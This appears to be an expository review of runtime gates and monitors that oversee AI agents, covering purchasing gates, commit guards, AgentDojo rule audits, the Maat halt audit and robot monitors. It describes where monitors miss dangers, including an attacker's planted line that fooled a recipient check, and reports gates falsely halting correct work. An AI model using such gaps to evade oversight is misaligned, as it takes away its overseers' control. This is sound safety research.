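In Besanson's remedy, the software applies the correction, recomputes everything that depends on it, and then runs every gate again on the corrected order, including the gate that made the correction. The strictest verdict applies. In the example, the authority gate would compare 124.80 with 111.88 and refer the order to a person. With this procedure, an audit of the 30 runs found no order that violated any gate's rules when it went through. The gates also never stopped an order that was clean, authorized and within budget.

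The guarantee depends on seven assumptions. Each gate must always return the same result for the same input, and the number of corrections must be limited. Replacing a value a second time must change nothing, and the replacement must satisfy the evidence gate. The software must recompute every dependent value and run every gate on the final version of the order. Everything relevant must stay the same between the last check and the purchase.

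Careful programming can handle most of these. The last is harder for a company with several agents, because another agent might spend the same budget in the meantime.

A designer who knows exactly which gates use which values could rerun only the gates that a correction affects. Besanson recommends rerunning every gate if that knowledge is incomplete, as it usually will be in a system that people keep changing.

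### Two corrections in different orders

The budget gate can correct orders too, by cutting the quantity to the most the remaining budgets allow. The result then depends on which correction comes first.

Suppose the agent wants ten units, the recorded unit cost is 5, the true unit cost is 10, and the cost budget is 60.

| Sequence | After the first correction | After the second correction |
|---|---|---|
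| Evidence gate, then budget gate | 10 units at 10, value 100 | 5 units at 10, value 50 |
| Budget gate, then evidence gate | 10 units at 5, value 50 (no cut needed) | 10 units at 10, value 100 |

The cost budget alone would allow six units, so the carbon budget presumably explains the cut to five. If the budget gate runs first, it passes the order unchanged because the order is within budget, and the evidence gate then puts it over budget. Rerunning every gate at the end would catch the overspend, but it would block an order that the other sequence reduces to fit the budget.

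Besanson tried both sequences on 243 test points, covering every combination of three values for the quantity, the wrong cost, the true cost and each of the two budgets. The results differed on 86 points (35%). On 200 randomly chosen points between those values, they differed on 150 (75%). The share evidently depends on the points chosen, so neither figure estimates how often the sequence would matter in practice.

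For these two corrections, fixing the cost before the quantity is clearly right. With three or more, a later correction may make an earlier one necessary again, and the software could repeat the corrections endlessly. Besanson leaves that problem unsolved, and recommends that companies treat the order of corrections as part of their policy and record it.

### Monitors that stop and monitors that edit

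Computer scientists have studied combinations of guards like these since well before AI agents. Fred Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) analyzed monitors that watch a program step by step and halt it just before it breaks a rule. It described each monitor as a security automaton, a set of states with a list of the steps each state allows. For a rule against sending messages after reading a file, the automaton needs two states. It starts in "no file read", which allows everything. Reading a file moves it to "file read", which does not allow sending. If the program then tries to send a message, the monitor halts it.

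Schneider proved that such monitors can enforce only safety properties, meaning rules that something bad never happens. They cannot guarantee that a customer who has paid will get the goods, because halting the seller's program doesn't deliver anything.

Monitors that only halt are easy to combine. Several running together enforce all their rules, because halting a program can never cause it to break another monitor's rule. But they also halt every harmless run that any one of them would halt. Schneider points out that a stricter policy still enforces the original one but may forbid harmless runs, and in the extreme case forbids everything.

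Monitors that edit actions instead of stopping them are harder to combine. *Compositional Runtime Enforcement* (Pinisetty and Tripakis, 2016) studied monitors that turn a sequence of events into one that obeys a rule. It considered running them in a chain, where each edits the output of the one before, and in parallel. In general, neither arrangement guarantees that the result obeys every rule, though both work for certain classes of rules. An extended version found that one way of running the monitors in parallel works for all regular properties, which are the rules that a machine with a fixed number of states can check.

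The purchasing agent's chain can fail because the evidence gate edits the budget gate's output, which may then no longer fit the budget. Designers therefore need to check any gate that makes corrections against all the others, but they can put a gate that only blocks anywhere in the sequence. In Besanson's model, when no gate makes corrections, the order of the gates does not affect the verdict, and adding a gate never makes it more lenient.

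### When a weighted score overrides a veto

Some systems add up the gates' scores instead of letting any single gate block an action. Suppose each gate gives a score from 0 (a veto) to 1, and the action goes ahead if the weighted total reaches 0.75. The authority gate has a weight of 0.5, the budget gate 0.3 and the evidence gate 0.2. If the evidence gate vetoes the action and the other two score it 1, the total is 0.8 and the action goes ahead. A veto from the budget gate limits the total to 0.7, and one from the authority gate limits it to 0.5, so either veto blocks the action.

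Besanson proves the general condition. Some vetoed action can get through exactly when

threshold ≤ total weight − smallest weight

With three gates of weight 1 and a threshold of 2.5, two gates cannot override the third's veto, because together they contribute at most 2. Weighted scores can therefore be safe, but protecting every veto requires a high threshold. In the example, the threshold would have to be above 0.8, so the system would reject an order that all three gates rated at 0.8, even though none of them vetoed it.

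Besanson also tested 66 sets of weights and four thresholds on all 125 combinations of verdicts that three gates can give. In 98 of those combinations, at least one gate's verdict was to stop the action. The worst choice of weights and threshold let through 48 of the 98. Giving one gate all the weight produces the same number, so 48 reflects a very bad rule rather than a typical one.

Adding scores makes more sense when the guards measure the same thing, as Anthropic's probe and external classifier do, than when they measure different things, such as price and permission. An affordable price is no evidence that the agent had permission to buy.

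### Errors that no gate covers

In Besanson's simulation, the three gates together did not detect any kind of error that all three missed individually. This is true by definition there, since the combined system detects an error only if at least one gate does, but it is easy to forget when a system has many gates.

Besanson put eight kinds of error into the data, two of which were wrong but plausible prices. No gate checked for these, and all 329 in one run got through. So did all 185 records that lacked information about where the data came from. A new gate that compared prices with past purchases might catch some of the wrong prices.

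These undetected errors can also spread. The evidence gate adds the values it accepts to its store of trusted records. If it accepts a wrong but plausible price, it may later use that price to "correct" another order. In simulations of daily purchasing, this happened about 15 times per run. Waiting for three consistent readings before trusting a value reduced the average to 0.2, and using the median of the last three values reduced it to 1.8. Simulations of weekly purchasing had fewer than two such corrections per run without either fix, and some runs had none, so Besanson's planned test of the two fixes failed there.

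The study establishes that gates can interfere with one another in these ways, but Besanson does not present it as a measurement of how often they do. The purchases came from a public retail dataset, but Besanson invented each record's age and source, as well as the error rates, and used no AI model. Measuring how often gates interfere would require records from real companies.

### Two unlike monitors on one workflow

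Gates that check different things can still complement each other. In *One Monitor Does Not Fit All*, Ferrando (2026) ran two monitors on a simulated agent that responds to computer incidents. The history monitor checks the sequence of events. It lets the agent repair a system only if the agent received approval within the last six steps and saved a backup within the last three. It also blocks reports that other software has labeled secret. The content monitor reads the text and destination of each report but does not track approvals. It blocks reports that are going to an unknown destination or contain a particular marker for secret keys. If either monitor rejects a request, the system blocks it.

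| Active monitors | Unsafe requests carried out (of 6) | Safe requests blocked (of 28) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 0 |
| History monitor | 2 | 0 |
| Content monitor | 2 | 0 |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

The history monitor missed a report to an unknown destination and a secret report with the wrong label. The content monitor missed a repair without approval and one whose approval was too old. Each monitor therefore missed two of the six unsafe requests. If these misses had been independent, one in nine unsafe requests would have got past both monitors on average. None did, because each monitor caught the two requests that the other missed. But Ferrando scripted all the requests to test these particular rules, and six unsafe requests are far too few to estimate a miss rate.

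A further test showed that the same rule can produce misses or false alarms, depending on the information available to the monitor. The rule allowed the agent to send a report on an incident only after approval for that incident. With complete information, the monitors blocked all six unsafe reports and allowed both safe ones. When Ferrando removed the incident numbers, approval for one incident let through a report on another. When the history monitor had access to the reporting system but not the system that recorded approvals, it blocked both safe reports.

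Ferrando's history monitor keeps its record after it blocks a request, and checks only whether the current request is allowed. If it treated a rejected attempt as a permanent violation, it would block every later request too, however harmless. Clearing the record after each rejection would avoid that, but would also erase approvals that are still valid.

### When the situation changes before the action

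Besanson's last assumption, that nothing changes between the final check and the action, often fails when several programs work on the same data. A commit guard therefore checks again when the change takes effect. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) compares three kinds of commit guard. A global guard blocks the action if anything in the system has changed since the agent looked. A version guard blocks it if the relevant record has changed. A condition guard checks whether the facts that made the action safe are still true.

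For example, an agent may want to publish a copy of validated data. If somebody then adds an audit note to the record, publishing is still safe, but the global guard and the version guard block it. If the data no longer passes validation, all three guards block it.

Zheng and colleagues tested 16 operations, such as restarting a job or granting access, and had another program change the data at the worst possible moment. Without a guard, 45.5% of the actions were unsafe. With any of the three guards, no action was unsafe if the conditions covered the danger. The team then added five dangers that the conditions did not cover.

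| Guard | Harmless changes that led to a block | Operations safely completed | Additional dangers let through (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global | 100% | 29.0% | 2 |
| Version | 80% | 38.1% | 2 |
| Condition | 0% | 74.4% | 5 |

The 80% figure reflects the mix of tests, because 80% of the harmless changes affected the record itself. The version guard might do much better or worse in a system with a different mix.

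The condition guard is the most precise, but it checks only the conditions that somebody thought to write down. It let an agent grant access after the approval had expired, because none of its conditions covered expiry. The cruder guards blocked this action only because the record had changed. Replacing a crude guard with a precise one can therefore remove protection that nobody knew the crude guard provided.

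Writing down the missing condition may not be enough either. One of the five dangers was deleting a file that another program had just started to use. A new condition caught this if the other program had finished recording its use of the file, but failed in all 100 trials where the two operations overlapped. It worked only after the team made the two programs take turns.

A guard also needs to get its information from somewhere other than the agent it checks. When the language model supplied the version number it had seen, 4.9% of decisions led to unsafe changes. The rate was 14.7% for Phi-4-mini, a small model that often copied the number wrongly. When the surrounding software kept the number, no decisions led to unsafe changes.

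What the agent does after a block also matters. Zheng and colleagues told four small models that an action had failed, in situations where trying again was never safe. When the models were told only that the version had changed and were given a possibly outdated copy of the data, they tried again 48.2% of the time. When they were told which condition had failed and given the current value, they tried again 1.6% of the time. The guard would block these repeated attempts too, but each one is another chance for an unsafe action to get through a gap in the guard's conditions. More capable models might need less explanation.

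### Rules that fire on harmless runs

Zheng and colleagues quote a finding from *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) that generic monitoring rules fired on 29.3% of harmless agent runs. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, who wrote that paper, used five rules, each requiring prior approval for one type of risky action: deleting something, switching off protection, moving money, sending data out, or changing a device or setting. They applied the rules to recorded runs from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do office tasks while attackers try to mislead them with hidden instructions.

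At least one rule fired on 1,354 of 1,931 successful attacks (70.1%) and on 36 of 123 harmless runs (29.3%). With so few harmless runs, the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from 22% to 38%.

The rules did badly mainly because the recordings contain no approvals. In AgentDojo the user gives one instruction at the start and never speaks again, so a rule against payments without approval fires on every payment. On the banking tasks, where payments are routine, the five rules together fired on 79.2% of harmless runs. On the travel tasks they fired on only 11.1% of harmless runs, but they also caught only 16.5% of successful attacks. In another benchmark, where agents must ask the user before changing anything, 52.5% of runs contained an approval before the change. The same rules would presumably raise fewer false alarms there, but that benchmark has no attacks to detect.

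When Kekatos and colleagues narrowed the rule from all transfers to only those to unknown recipients, false alarms on banking tasks fell from 44% to 24%, and detection fell from 79.2% to 70.0%. Those false alarm rates come from only 25 harmless runs, but across 700 harmless banking runs by many models, the narrower rule removed 75 false alarms and added none.

Attackers could also exploit the new rule. A single planted line that made the attacker's account look like a known recipient defeated the check in 94% of the cases it would otherwise have flagged. Trusting only recipients returned by the agent's lookups stopped this attack without adding false alarms or reducing detections.

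If one run in 100 were an attack, about 2.4% of the alarms from the five generic rules would be correct. Kekatos and colleagues therefore suggest using the rules to select runs for human review, not to block actions. Their study analyzed recordings of past runs, so no rule interrupted an agent. The 29.3% figure is the share of harmless runs that could have been stopped, and it does not measure how much work would have been lost.

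### An audit of 94 halts

*Maat* (Elina, 2026) reports what happened when gates interrupted agents. Maat is a proprietary system that checks the information one AI agent passes to the next against a written contract, which sets terms such as the largest discount a customer may get. It uses fixed rules and no language model. Elina planted errors in the data and tested the system on six simulated workflows, from hospital triage to insurance claims.

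The first version of the paper reported that Maat improved results in all six. Elina then found a fault in the scoring for three workflows. It counted any early halt as a prevented error, so a gate that stopped correct work for no reason got full marks.

Elina went through all 94 halts by hand. Maat had stopped the planted error in 45 of them and a different but genuine error in 13. One halt was a reasonable referral to a person. The other 35, or 37%, were false alarms.

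Of the 35 false alarms, 22 came from gates affecting one another. Maat's circuit breaker, which reacts to repeated failures, kept its memory from earlier trials. This switched the checks to their strictest level, which required every value to state its source. The source check looked in only one place and missed sources the agents had given elsewhere. Testing it at its normal level would not have revealed the problem, because sources were optional at that level.

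The remaining halts had simpler causes. Eight occurred because a valid empty answer, such as no known allergies, looked like missing data. In four, an agent had correctly refused an insurance claim, but the contract expected a payment. In one, the software read a count of transactions as a tax rate.

The table compares results with and without Maat. Some halts could not be linked to a genuine error under the corrected scoring, so the table shows results for two ways of treating them.

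| Workflow | Halts | False alarms | Change in score, unlinked halts left out | Change in score, unlinked halts counted as failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business sales | 20 | 8 | +29.1% | −15.9% |
| Hospital triage | 22 | 17 | +11.1% | −60.8% |
| Software development | 7 | 3 | +0.8% | −23.1% |
| Process analysis | 5 | 0 | +7.7% | +7.7% |
| Online retail | 18 | 1 | +10.6% | +8.3% |
| Health insurance | 22 | 6 | +19.1% | −21.1% |

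Leaving out the unlinked halts makes Maat look better than it is, because this removes most of its mistakes. It also leaves only 9 of 25 trials for hospital triage. Counting all the unlinked halts as failures is somewhat too harsh, since the scoring could not link 39 halts and Elina judged only 35 false. This method also treats a halted task as worthless, when a person could often finish it. The two methods give opposite results in four of the six workflows.

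About 63% of Maat's halts were justified, compared with 11% of the arrhythmia alarms at UCSF. But a false halt ends the work, whereas a nurse can ignore a false alarm. Elina has since corrected the faults and tested the corrections on saved outputs, but not yet in new runs.

### Robot monitors compared with never intervening

A guard can detect failures well and still do more harm than good. *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) examined this with simulated robot arms controlled by AI models. Monitors checked for signs of failure, such as a lack of progress or jerky movement. If a monitor raised an alarm, the robot stopped, reset and started again. Without a monitor, a failing robot continued until the 220-step limit and then reset.

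The team measured cost in resets, and set the time for a typical successful attempt at a tenth of a reset. A failed attempt needs a reset either way, so stopping it early saves only the remaining time. A false alarm costs a whole reset and another attempt. The monitor breaks even when its false alarm rate is

p / (1 − p) × d × s / c

where p is the share of attempts that fail, d is the detection rate, s is the saving from each detected failure and c is the cost of each false alarm.

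The monitor that looked for lack of progress detected 87.9% of failed attempts, which made up 13.7% of all attempts. It detected them at step 133 on average, which saved 87 steps, or about 0.09 resets. Each false alarm wasted about 1.24 resets, as much as 14 detected failures saved. The monitor would therefore break even at a false alarm rate of 1.01%, but its actual rate was 7.25%.

Over 1,000 attempts, this monitor would save about 11 resets by stopping 121 failing attempts early and lose about 78 through 63 false alarms. The team had set its threshold to give a 5% false alarm rate on other data, but that rate would also have been too high. Even a detector that recognized every failure at the first step would lose more resets than it saved if its false alarm rate exceeded a limit of 2.0 to 3.3%, depending on the robot's AI model and on when the false alarms occurred.

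Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues compared 15 combinations of monitor and test conditions. On five standard measures of detection and timing, the monitors passed 61 of 75 tests. None of the 15 had a demonstrably lower cost than never intervening, though some of the differences were too small and uncertain to show a higher cost either. When the team instead chose thresholds to minimize cost, the threshold in five of eight setups was so high that the monitor never raised an alarm.

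The standard measures overstated the monitors' performance, partly because every failure lasted the full 220 steps. Counting steps could separate failures from successes perfectly by the end of an attempt, when it was too late to help. When the team used only the early part of each attempt, the lack-of-progress monitor's score fell from 0.979 to 0.637, where 0.5 is chance level.

Instead of resetting after an alarm, the robot could pause, put down what it was holding if necessary, pull back and continue. With the same alarms, this reduced the monitors' overhead by a factor of between 3 and 13. Even so, no monitor was demonstrably worthwhile for the stronger robot models. For weaker models that failed more often, one monitor produced a net saving in three of six evaluations, of at most 0.043 resets per completed task.

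These results call for caution mainly because a failure in the simulations only wastes the robot's time. They might be very different for a robot that could break something or injure someone. From the figures above, the lack-of-progress monitor would be worth using if each stop also prevented damage equivalent to a little over half a reset. The study also covered only two robot models and simple recovery movements, so better responses may exist.

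The same arithmetic applies to agents that handle money or data. Suppose a company used the five rules from Kekatos and colleagues to block actions, and one run in 1,000 was an attack. The rules would be worth using only if a successful attack did at least about 420 times as much harm as wrongly stopping a harmless run. If one run in 100 was an attack, the ratio would have to be at least about 41. Either condition could easily hold for large bank transfers, but probably not for most office email.
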